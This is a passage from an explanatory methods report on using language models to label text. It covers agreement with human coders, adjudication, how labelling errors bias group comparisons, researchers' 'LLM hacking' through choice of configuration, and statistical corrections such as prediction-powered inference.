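The models mostly did well on texts that people find easy, which would be unlikely if their errors came from weaknesses specific to models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to ambiguity in the texts or the codebooks. When they clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among people and between people and the more capable models. This is good evidence that the old wording was at fault, because clearer wording would not have increased agreement among people if the models had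 been the only problem. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders.

The three PhD students also ran the study, so they knew what they hoped to find. They had checked and revised the codebooks, which GPT-5.5 had helped to draft from the published articles. People who have just edited rules probably interpret them more uniformly than outside coders would, and rules in a model's own phrasing may suit models. Nakamura and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with three studies that had their own detailed codebooks, and the main findings held.

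Similar rates of agreement can also hide different kinds of error. Suppose two people each label 20 of 100 texts "yes", but differ on 10 texts, five in each direction. A model also differs from each of them on 10 texts, always by answering "yes" where the person answers "no". Every pair of raters agrees on 90% of the texts, so the agreement rate does not distinguish the model from another person, even though the model labels 30 texts "yes" and each person labels only 20.

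Models and people can also misread an item in the same way, and then the item doesn't look ambiguous. Even mistakes that only models make can go unnoticed if all the models make them, as with the dialect bias that Törnberg found in all 19 models.

This matters for the workflow that Nakamura and colleagues recommend. Researchers first label a small random sample by hand to improve the codebook. They then run several models and read the texts on which the models disagree. To account for the ambiguity that remains, they calculate upper and lower bounds on the study's results. Comparing models is an easy way to find borderline cases, but it can't reveal errors that all the models share. The random sample is therefore essential, and researchers should probably keep adding to it after the codebook is final.

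Researchers still have good reason to let some human labels prevail. One of the 14 studies is about climate securitisation, roughly the practice of presenting climate change as a security threat. A researcher who adopts such a concept gets to decide what it covers, and a model that applies a different definition has measured something else. Hired coders don't have this authority. Once the researcher has decided a case, they should record the decision in the codebook so that every later rater, human or model, can apply it.

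### Rules that change during the grading

Researchers often don't know how they would judge a case until they see it. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automated checks of a model's output. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones when they saw kinds of output they hadn't anticipated.

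The same thing can happen with experts and exact answers. After the final runs of the physics test, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two questions had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they allowed for the conventions the agents had chosen. This was fair to the agents, but the researchers could only write that part of the marking scheme after seeing the answers.

Criteria drift can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a researcher labels 200 random transcripts and decides halfway through that sarcastic remarks no longer count as the behaviour. A model given the final codebook disagrees with the researcher on 16 of the first 100 transcripts and 7 of the last 100. Most of the extra nine disagreements probably come from the old rule, and the researcher would agree with the model's labels on rereading those transcripts.

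Revising the rules while looking at the model's labels can also make the model look better than it is, because researchers may gradually shift their definition of the concept to match those labels. Some revisions will be improvements, since the labels may reveal a real gap in the rules, but agreement would rise even if the revisions were not improvements.

To detect drift, a researcher can relabel some early items at the end, without seeing the old labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones much more often than they do for recently graded items, the rule has probably changed. The researcher should then relabel the early items under the final rule and measure the model's performance on new texts.

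### Disputes about judgement

Some questions have no answer that anyone can derive or look up yet, such as which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this judgement about AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions, many of which it had inferred from 93 proposals written by people.

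Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one pair's preferences with the scores of the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

Agreement was 53% before any discussion, barely above chance. After discussion, it was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Persuasion within a pair can't easily explain the improvement, because the other pair wasn't there. Part of the improvement came from discussions that revealed that one person had misread a proposal. Counting only strongly held preferences will also have raised agreement, so the 15-point gain can't all be attributed to discussion.

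The benchmark keeps only confident preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points. This leaves 92 pairs of proposals, on which humans agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores in a pair may come from different people. For 50 of the pairs, one other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83%.

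The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so 60% is only weak evidence that Fable 5 does better than chance. There is stronger evidence that it does worse than the human estimate, which is 17 points higher.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18. Random choices would match so few less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it, which may explain the result. Fable 5 may therefore have a consistent preference that differs from the researchers', rather than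 no judgement.

General ability does not seem to be enough for this task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

#### What a gap from the experts means

Nobody knows which of these proposals would have led to better research, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts. How much that reveals about a model's judgement depends on why the experts agree with each other. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better. Here are two hypothetical ways to get the same results:

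| | Experts' mistakes are independent | Experts share an outlook |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts agree with each other | 77% | 77% |
| Model agrees with experts | 60% | 60% |
| Expert picks the better proposal | 87% | 65% |
| Model picks the better proposal | 64% | 84% |

In the middle column, each expert makes mistakes independently. Agreement of 77% between experts then implies that each is right 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with them 60% of the time is right 64% of the time. In the last column, the experts belong to the same research community and share a view of what good work looks like. This view favours the better proposal 70% of the time, and each expert follows it 87% of the time. The model's mistakes are unrelated to the shared view, and it is a much better judge than the experts, but its benchmark score is the same as in the middle column.

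The middle column is probably closer to the truth. The filters select for pairs in which a confident researcher saw a large difference in quality, and some of those differences must be plain flaws, such as a method that would not work. But agreement figures alone can't rule out the last column, and researchers in any field share some outlook.

Filtering for agreement also narrows what the benchmark measures. The initial 53% agreement suggests that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. The filters remove the close calls and most of the proposals that researchers felt unsure about. These may include unconventional ideas, where good judgement would be especially valuable. A model could reach 77% by learning to recognise proposals that most researchers would reject, and still be no help in choosing among the plausible ones.

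#### Using outcomes instead

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoid the problem by scoring results. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model or expert only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. If a model needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that takes the expert 20, its *compute multiplier* is 2.

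Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison is demanding because at least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted. Models therefore seem to have reached or passed expert level at this kind of research judgement, but they lag far behind the experts on Baig and colleagues' benchmark.

The two results are compatible. In *TasteVal*, the research problem is fixed, the score is easy to verify, and the model can learn from one experiment before it designs the next. Baig and colleagues ask which project deserves the effort, and the model gets no feedback. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.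 Chandra and colleagues have the same impression of physics, where agents asked for new problems tended to dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting.

Models may really be worse at choosing questions than at answering them. But the results that show whether a question was worth choosing take the longest to arrive, so researchers have little to judge by except each other's preferences. A test like Jaffe and Sherburn's would have to run for years to distinguish bad choices from ones that researchers merely dislike.

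### Reviewing both sides in the same way

*Adjudication* is a further review that settles cases on which raters disagree. It can easily favour one side. An adjudicator who knows which label came from the model may hold that against it, or defer to it, and a review of disputes alone misses the errors that both sides share. A fairer procedure would go like this:

1. Collect the human and model labels separately, under the same version of the codebook.
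2. Take the disputed cases, or a random sample of them, and add a random sample of the cases on which the two labels agree.
3. Shuffle them. The adjudicator labels each case without seeing the existing labels or knowing whether there was a dispute.
4. Wherever the adjudicator, the person and the model do not all agree, show the adjudicator the existing labels in random order, without saying who gave them. Each comes with a reason of no more than two sentences, so that a model can't win by writing more. The reason has to point to something the adjudicator can check, such as a step in a calculation, a passage in the transcript or a rule in the codebook.
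5. The adjudicator decides that the person was wrong, the model was wrong, both were wrong, or the codebook does not settle the case.
6. If the codebook changes as a result, apply the new wording to every label, including those that nobody disputed. Then measure performance on new cases.

It is important to be able to leave a case unsettled. Ansari and colleagues count wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions together as benchmark errors, which works for judging a benchmark. But someone comparing people with models needs to separate them, because a wrong reference answer is a person's mistake, while an ambiguous question may have no right answer.

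Suppose people label 1,000 random transcripts from the running example and disagree with the model on 150. An adjudicator reviews all of these and one in five of the other 850:

| | Transcripts | Reviewed | Model wrong | Person wrong | Unsettled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels differ | 150 | 150 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Labels agree | 850 | 170 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Counted from the disputes alone, the error rates are 9% of transcripts for the model and 5% for the people. But each shared error in the sample represents about five in the full set, so there are probably about 20 in all. Including them would raise the error rates to 11% for the model and 7% for the people. The estimate of 20 is rough, since the exact interval for 4 in 170 corresponds to between 5 and 50 shared errors, but the correction is large enough to matter and required only 170 extra readings.

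The adjudicator can be wrong too. A human adjudicator with the same training as the original raters will probably miss the same subtle cases, which would make the human labels look better than they are. When the correct label depends on a fact, the adjudicator should therefore go back to the source or redo the calculation. When it depends only on how a rule is applied, a second adjudicator can independently review some of the cases, and frequent disagreement between the two would suggest that the codebook still needs work.

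When a dispute comes down to judgement, an adjudicator only adds another opinion. It is better to keep both labels, record how many qualified people agree with each, and return to the question when there is a result. For example, a funder could pay for some research proposals that only the experts liked and some that only the model liked, and see which produced better work.

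## How do rating errors change a study's conclusions?

Most studies use labels to compare groups or to relate the labels to another variable. Label errors can shrink a real difference or create a false one, and readers cannot tell which has happened from the model's overall accuracy.

### Errors that are equally common in both groups

Suppose the 50,000 transcripts come from two versions of a chatbot, 25,000 from each. In this variant of the running example, 10% of the old version's conversations show the behaviour, and 14% of the new version's do. The model has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90% for both, so it flags

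$$0.80 \times 10\% + 0.10 \times 90\% = 17\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.80 \times 14\% + 0.10 \times 86\% = 19.8\%$$

The true gap of 4 points has shrunk to 2.8. If recall and specificity are the same in both groups, the general rule is

$$\text{reported gap} = \text{true gap} \times (\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

Here the multiplier is 0.7. The relative difference shrinks even more. The behaviour is 40% more common in the new version, but flags are only 16% more common.

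Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. It doesn't change the direction of the difference, but it can make the difference undetectable in a smaller study. With 600 transcripts per version, the p-value would typically be 0.03 using the true labels and 0.21 using the model's labels. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. It would take about three times as many transcripts to make up for the model's errors.

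Attenuation can be worse when the label is the explanatory variable instead of the outcome. In the original running example, 47% of flagged transcripts and 2.4% of unflagged ones contain the behaviour. If the behaviour makes users 10 points less likely to return the next day, the return rates for flagged and unflagged transcripts will differ by only about 4.5 points.

Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, studied the effects of mislabelling with simulations and two real datasets. They conclude that it "is rarely going to overturn conclusions" and mostly makes estimated effects moderately smaller. They warn that this conclusion changes when errors are related to the variables in the study.

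### Errors that are more common in one group

Now suppose both versions show the behaviour in 10% of conversations and the rating model catches 80% of those cases, but its specificity is 90% for the old version and 94% for the new one, perhaps because the new version's plainer writing triggers fewer false alarms. The rating model flags 17% of the old version's transcripts and 13.4% of the new version's, so the researcher reports an improvement of 3.6 points even though the behaviour is equally common in both.

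| Transcripts per version | Reported gap | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 3.6 points | −2.7 to 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 2,500 | 3.6 points | 1.6 to 5.6 | 0.0004 |
| 25,000 | 3.6 points | 3.0 to 4.2 | below 10⁻²⁸ |

A larger corpus makes the false result look more certain, because it reduces the random variation around the gap but not the bias. With 25,000 transcripts per version, the confidence interval excludes the true value of zero by a wide margin.

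The model's overall accuracy is 90.8% in this example and 88.8% in the previous one, so the more accurate model leads to the worse conclusion. An ordinary spot check would probably miss the problem, because people would have to label about 800 transcripts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference in specificity.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give the general result for a linear regression with the model's label as the outcome. The bias in a coefficient equals the coefficient from the same regression with the model's *error* as the outcome. In the comparison of two versions, the bias is the difference between their average errors. The model overcounts by 7 points for the old version and 3.4 for the new one, which produces the false gap of 3.6. In the first example it overcounts by 7 and 5.8 points, so the measured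 gap is 1.2 points smaller than the true one.

High accuracy limits how much rating errors can bias a result, although *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias". In a comparison of two groups of equal size, errors at that rate can shift the gap by at most 10 percentage points, which happens when they all fall in one group and in the same direction. Many published differences are smaller than that.

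Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects, using 10,000 patient records and three imaginary annotators. The true effect, a coefficient in a logistic regression, was 1.0. The first annotator got 15% of the labels wrong at random, and its estimate was 0.62. The second was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the side effects among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the other patients, and its estimate was 0.37. The third was 93.8% accurate, but its misses were mostly among patients not on the new drug, and its estimate was 1.43.

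They then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils, in which trained raters had scored the pupils' essays. The human scores gave an effect size of 0.44. The models' scores gave effect sizes from 0.19 to 0.35, all of which still supported the conclusion that the programme worked. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect size closest to the human estimate.

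The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. With human labels, the difference was about 24 percentage points. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from two of the eight showed the opposite. Two models with opposite results labeled half of the news fragments differently. Disagreement on that scale suggests that they were applying different definitions of attributing news to an official, so better instructions might have helped more than a better model.

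### How often do conclusions change?

Two reanalyses are too few to show how common such problems are. Baumann and colleagues tested how often they occur in 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey answers. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which says that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One hypothesis, for example, is that Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour manifestos do. Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct and counted four kinds of error:

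| Error | Definition | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False positive | Only the model's labels show a significant difference | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| False negative | Only the human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Wrong sign | Both do, but in opposite directions | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong size | Both do, in the same direction, but the sizes differ | 41% | 77% | |
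| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | Excludes errors of size | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The first row is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two rows are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The size figures are the average difference between the estimate from the model's labels and the estimate from the human labels, relative to the human estimate. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the resulting estimate was within 10% of the human one only 2.7% of the time.

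The much-quoted figure of 31% is the average of the error rates where there was no difference (26%) and where there was one (32% + 4%), not simply the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that went wrong. How far a reader should trust a significant result also depends on how often researchers in the field test true hypotheses. At GPT-4o's error rates, if half of the tested hypotheses are true, about a third of the significant results are false or have the wrong sign. If one in five is true, that share rises to nearly two thirds.

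Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. Whether a comparison had produced a significant difference accounted for 57% of the explained variation, the task for 21%, distance from the significance threshold for 10% and label quality for 8%. Some models had a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion when detecting humour, and some had a risk above 65% when classifying ideology. In one task about essays, the labels had a high F1 score of 0.93 but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

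The regression explained only 15% of the variation, so these factors are of little use for predicting which particular conclusion will be wrong.

Prompt design accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation, but this doesn't show that wording is unimportant. The regression compared prompts with and without examples, and detailed prompts with short ones, but ignored differences between paraphrases. It also held label quality constant, although better labels are the main benefit of a good prompt. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) finds that the effect of wording depends heavily on the task. Labels were unstable for tasks that call for interpretation and fairly robust for tasks that rely on outside knowledge.

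### How far to trust the 31%

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If people find 50 cases among 500 texts in one group and 70 among 500 in the other, the p-value is 0.053. If the model finds 71 in the second group instead, the p-value falls to 0.043 and the comparison counts as a false positive, although the two estimates are almost the same. In the experiment, the false positive rate rose to nearly 70% when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05. In *Language Model Hacking*, a detailed reply, Dallas Card argues that this reflects the fragility of any fixed threshold more than a weakness of language models.

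Card also doubts that the groups are really the same in the hypotheses where no significant difference was found. Almost any two groups in social data differ at least slightly, and a test on human labels may have too few texts to detect the difference. Splitting the texts at random would be the cleanest test, because there would then be no systematic difference between the groups. Card points out that Baumann and colleagues included such splits but made little use of them.

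Closeness to the 0.05 significance threshold can't explain every error. Baumann and colleagues found that errors remained common when the p-value from the human labels was far from 0.05. It also can't explain why two significant results would point in opposite directions.

About half of the hypotheses came from the researchers' own splits of the data, such as texts that contain the word "economy" against texts that don't. Card considers many of these poorly motivated. They may also encourage false positives, because the word that defines the group can influence the model's label. This affects the disagreement with Bisbee and Spirling, whose reassurance depends on errors being unrelated to the groups. That assumption is least likely to hold for keyword splits, but real studies can also have errors that are related to the groups. Törnberg found that models judge African American Vernacular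 English less professional, which would distort any comparison between groups that write differently.

The human labels are the other weak point. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which makes the reference labels more reliable but leaves fewer hard texts than a real corpus would contain. Many tasks had only one human label per text, so disagreement could not be detected. The filtering also undermines their finding that the risk is unrelated to how well people agree, because many tasks showed perfect human agreement after filtering, so agreement could hardly predict the risk.

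Conclusions probably also change sometimes when one group of human labellers replaces another, but Baumann and colleagues compared the models only with random baselines, so their study does not show how often. Nakamura and colleagues asked subject specialists to label 20 texts from each of two political science studies. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled consistently, but only 60% on texts that divided the models. A study with many texts that divide the models could reach different conclusions if a different specialist labelled them.

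### Evidence from newer models

The models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The risk fell from 50% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 37% for the one with 8 billion, and only to 32% for the one with 70 billion. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with the strongest models of 2026, so their error rate is unknown, though it is probably lower.

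The choice of model can affect a study's results. Researchers can test this without relying on imperfect human labels, by changing the model and checking whether the estimate changes. Ludwig and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts each. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's later share returns. The estimated relationship varied in size and direction with the model and prompt. They found the same problem when they studied which politicians sponsor bills on which topics.

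Yin, Vu and Persico (*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, 2026) reran a popular method for estimating which jobs AI will affect, in which a model rates occupational tasks against a rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across three frontier models. According to one of the researchers, in the IZA World of Labor article *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, the share of highly exposed occupations ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

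These differences also affected estimates of AI's effect on the labour market. At the county level, the estimated effect was negative and significant with one model's ratings, and positive but not significant with another's. The positive estimate is compatible with a small negative effect, so this is weaker than a true reversal. Still, readers who saw only one version would draw different conclusions depending on which one they saw.

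Exposure to AI is a vague concept, though, and newer models may simply interpret it in different ways. Results are more encouraging for better-defined labels. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one study's vague codebook, agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. If models differ mainly because the instructions are unclear, clearer instructions should also make a study's conclusions depend less on which model is used, unless the remaining errors favour one group.

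So researchers should not apply the exact figure of 31% to a study done today. But the mechanism behind it does not depend on the generation of models, and researchers still need to know how the errors are distributed across the groups they compare.

### Choosing the result

A researcher who can change the model and prompt can also look for the combination that gives a preferred answer. Baumann and colleagues use the term *LLM hacking* for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model or prompt, whether or not the researcher intended them. The name comes from *p-hacking*, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

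For 94% of the tested hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did have a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. With only the seven best models, researchers could still create a difference in 70% of cases and hide one in 68%.

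Any long search would produce some of these false positives. With 18 models and at least five prompts, each task had at least 90 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur 99% of the time. The combinations are not independent, since they label the same texts, but the 94% figure is still less surprising than it looks. The reversals are more worrying, because chance should very rarely turn a real difference into a significant one in the opposite direction.

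Researchers who label with a language model can cheaply search for a setup that gives the result they want, and the search is hard to detect. With human annotators, they would have to recruit and pay a new team for every attempt. A model can relabel the corpus overnight, and the paper need only mention the final prompt. Card points out that the easiest way to get a chosen result is probably to try a variety of weaker models, so readers have reason to be suspicious if a study uses a weak or unusual model without explaining why.

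#### Fixing the configuration in advance

The obvious safeguard is to register the configuration before labelling the corpus. The registration should give the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the rule for converting replies into labels, the treatment of refusals, the hypothesis and the statistical test.

Researchers have to try out prompts before they can register one. They can do this on a pilot sample while a colleague hides which group each text belongs to, so that nobody can see which prompt favours which result. They can then choose the configuration that agrees best with blind human labels and measure its performance on new texts.

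Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, adopted several safeguards in response to Baumann and colleagues' findings. The task was to identify claims worth fact-checking in online messages, many of them hateful. They tested 12 models with two kinds of prompt and published the results for all 24 configurations. Each model labelled every claim three times, and the majority label counted. If all three labels differed, or the majority label differed from the first human annotator's, a second person decided without knowing which label came from the model. The best configuration matched the first annotator on only about 59% of the claims, so publishing all the results would not have made the labels good enough without the second person.

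A dishonest researcher can get around advance registration by labeling the whole corpus in 50 ways and then registering the one that gives the preferred result. Registration also doesn't prevent honest errors. A researcher who registered the model from the two-version example would still find the false gap of 3.6 points.

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) points out that companies regularly retire their models, after which nobody can repeat the labelling with the exact version used. If researchers also labelled the material with a model whose weights can be downloaded, others could at least repeat that second labelling.

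#### Reporting several configurations

Researchers can also register several configurations and report the result for each. This is a form of *multiverse analysis*, which shows how a result varies across all the reasonable ways of doing a study. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends varying the model and the prompt, and running the same prompt several times. Yang and Wang recommend rerunning the main estimates with several strong models, much as economists rerun a regression with different control variables.

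Card is sceptical because it is hard to say which configurations are reasonable, and running them all is expensive. But three or four strong models from different developers, with a few prompts each, would be enough to show whether a result depends on one arbitrary choice. Adding weak models would mostly widen the spread without revealing much more.

It is less clear what to do when the configurations disagree. Accepting a result only if every configuration supports it reduces false positives but misses more real differences. GPT-4o produced a false positive 26% of the time and found a real difference, with the right sign, 64% of the time. If three configurations each performed as well as GPT-4o and made their mistakes independently, all three would produce the same kind of false positive less than 2% of the time, but they would all find a real difference only 26% of the time. Real models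 share many errors, so the protection against false positives would be weaker. It is more sensible to report the whole range of estimates and then read the texts that cause the disagreement.

If those texts turn out to be ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result under both extreme readings. Suppose 8% of the old version's transcripts and 12% of the new version's clearly show the behaviour, and another 5% of each are ambiguous. The true share is then between 8% and 13% for the old version and between 12% and 17% for the new one. The new version's share could be anywhere from 1 point lower to 9 points higher, so the data do not establish that it is worse. This range is very cautious, because its ends assume that every ambiguous transcript shows the behaviour in one group and none does in the other.

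The range also assumes that the clear labels are right. An error that all the models share, such as the dialect bias, could make a false difference between two groups of speakers look robust. Detecting such an error requires blind human labels from both groups.

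## Can a small human-labelled sample correct the model's ratings?

Blind human labels for a random sample show how often the model is wrong and in which direction, so researchers can use them to correct the result. In the running example, the model flags 17% of the 50,000 transcripts, but only 10% show the behaviour. To get from 17% to 10%, researchers need to estimate how far the errors shift the total, but they don't need to find all 5,500 wrong labels.

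### Solving for the true share

The older of the two main corrections comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Flags come from real cases that the model catches and from non-cases that it flags by mistake. If π is the true share of cases,

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{recall} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.17 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.70} = 0.10$$

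Rating errors multiply the gap between two groups by 0.7, the same number as the denominator, so dividing by it restores the original gap. But the division also magnifies any error in the inputs. If specificity in the human-labelled sample happened to be 92% instead of 90%, the estimated share would rise from 10% to 12.5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in recall and specificity. If the human-labelled sample contains $n_1$ cases and $n_0$ non-cases, and the model labels *N* items and flags a share *p* of them, the variance of the estimate is approximately

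$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{n_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{\text{recall}(1-\text{recall})}{n_1}}{(\text{recall}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain about 50 cases and 450 non-cases, which gives the corrected estimate a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. But if the researcher ignored the model and counted the cases in the same 500 transcripts, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/500}$, or 1.34 points. The corrected estimate is less precise because it uses the sample only to measure the model's recall and specificity, not the share of transcripts that are cases.

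Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats human labels alone. If a model judge's recall and specificity are equal and it can label unlimited items, both must be at least 85% when half of the items are cases, and higher for any other share. At 90%, the true share of cases must be between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough, so whether the method helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

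### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need recall or specificity. The researcher takes the model's average over the whole corpus and adds the mean difference between human and model labels in a random sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{model}_{\text{corpus}} + (\text{human}_{\text{sample}} - \text{model}_{\text{sample}})$$

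In a typical sample of 500 transcripts, people find 50 cases and the model flags 85. The mean difference between human and model ratings is −7 percentage points, which corrects the model's rate from 17% to 10%.

The standard error of the corrected estimate depends on the differences between the human and model labels, which are −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. False alarms make up 9% of the transcripts and misses 2%, so the variance of these differences is 0.09 + 0.02 − 0.07², or 0.105. With 500 human labels, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.105/500}$, or 1.45 points. This is smaller than 2.0 points but still slightly larger than the standard error from the human labels alone.

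The plain correction does badly here because it counts every flag as a full case, although more than half of the flags are false alarms. Suppose that by chance the sample contains 95 flagged transcripts instead of 85, and people find 55 cases. The human labels alone give 11%. Because of the extra flags, the estimate should come down a little, but the plain correction lowers it to 9% (17 + 11 − 19).

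A weighted version, called PPI++, makes only part of this adjustment:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\text{model}_{\text{corpus}} - \text{model}_{\text{sample}})$$

A weight λ of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's ratings. For yes-or-no labels, the best weight is the share of real cases among flagged transcripts minus the share among unflagged ones. Here that is 47% − 2.4%, or about 0.45. The estimate becomes 11% + 0.45 × (17% − 19%), or 10.1%.

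| Method, with 500 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---:|
| Solving from recall and specificity | 2.00 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.45 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.34 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 1.11 points |

### How many human labels the model is worth

The gain from the weighted version depends on ρ, the correlation between human and model labels. The correction removes a share ρ² of the variance. In the running example,

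$$\rho^2 = \frac{(0.08 - 0.10 \times 0.17)^2}{(0.10 \times 0.90)(0.17 \times 0.83)} \approx 0.31$$

where 0.08 is the share of transcripts that are real cases and that the model flags. The 500 human labels are then worth about 500 / (1 − 0.3125), or 727. In other words, 50,000 model labels add as much precision as 227 more human labels. If reading a transcript takes five minutes, that saves about 19 hours of work, which is useful but a long way from replacing the readers.

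The gain is much smaller for rare behaviours. If only 1% of transcripts showed the behaviour, the same recall and specificity would give a ρ² of 0.05, and adding the model's labels would help as much as collecting 5% more human labels. If half the transcripts showed it, ρ² would be 0.49 and the model's labels would nearly double the effective sample size.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a version of the formula that also works when people have labelled a large part of the data:

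$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

Here *n* is the number of human labels and *N* is the total number of items. The paper also presents evalstats, free software that applies the weighted correction to nine common statistical tests. In the paper's simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 increased the effective number of human labels by about half, and one with a ρ² of 0.6 more than doubled it. Arawjo therefore advises researchers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and to drop any judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

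The model in the running example falls between these limits. Whether it is worth using depends on what a human label costs, which is also why Arawjo treats 0.4 as a rule of thumb. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores per group, a judge at 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels, which people could often produce in an afternoon.

### Correcting comparisons and regressions

A researcher who wants to compare groups needs to know how the errors differ between them. *Design-based supervised learning*, or DSL, handles this by replacing each model label with a corrected one before the regression. In its simplest form, the corrected label is

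$$\text{model label} + \frac{\text{human label} - \text{model label}}{\text{chance of selection for human labelling}}$$

for texts that people have labelled, and just the model's label for the rest.

If people label 1% of the transcripts, a false alarm in the sample gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01, or −99, and a missed case gets 0 + 1/0.01, or 100. These values are too extreme to describe a single transcript because each one also stands for about 99 similar errors that nobody has checked. A typical sample of 500 has 45 false alarms and 10 missed cases, so the corrected labels add up to 8,500 − 4,500 + 1,000, or 5,000, the true number of cases. The researcher then uses the corrected labels as the outcome in the regression, with standard errors that reflect the extra variation. The full method can also use other information about each text to improve the model's label before correcting it.

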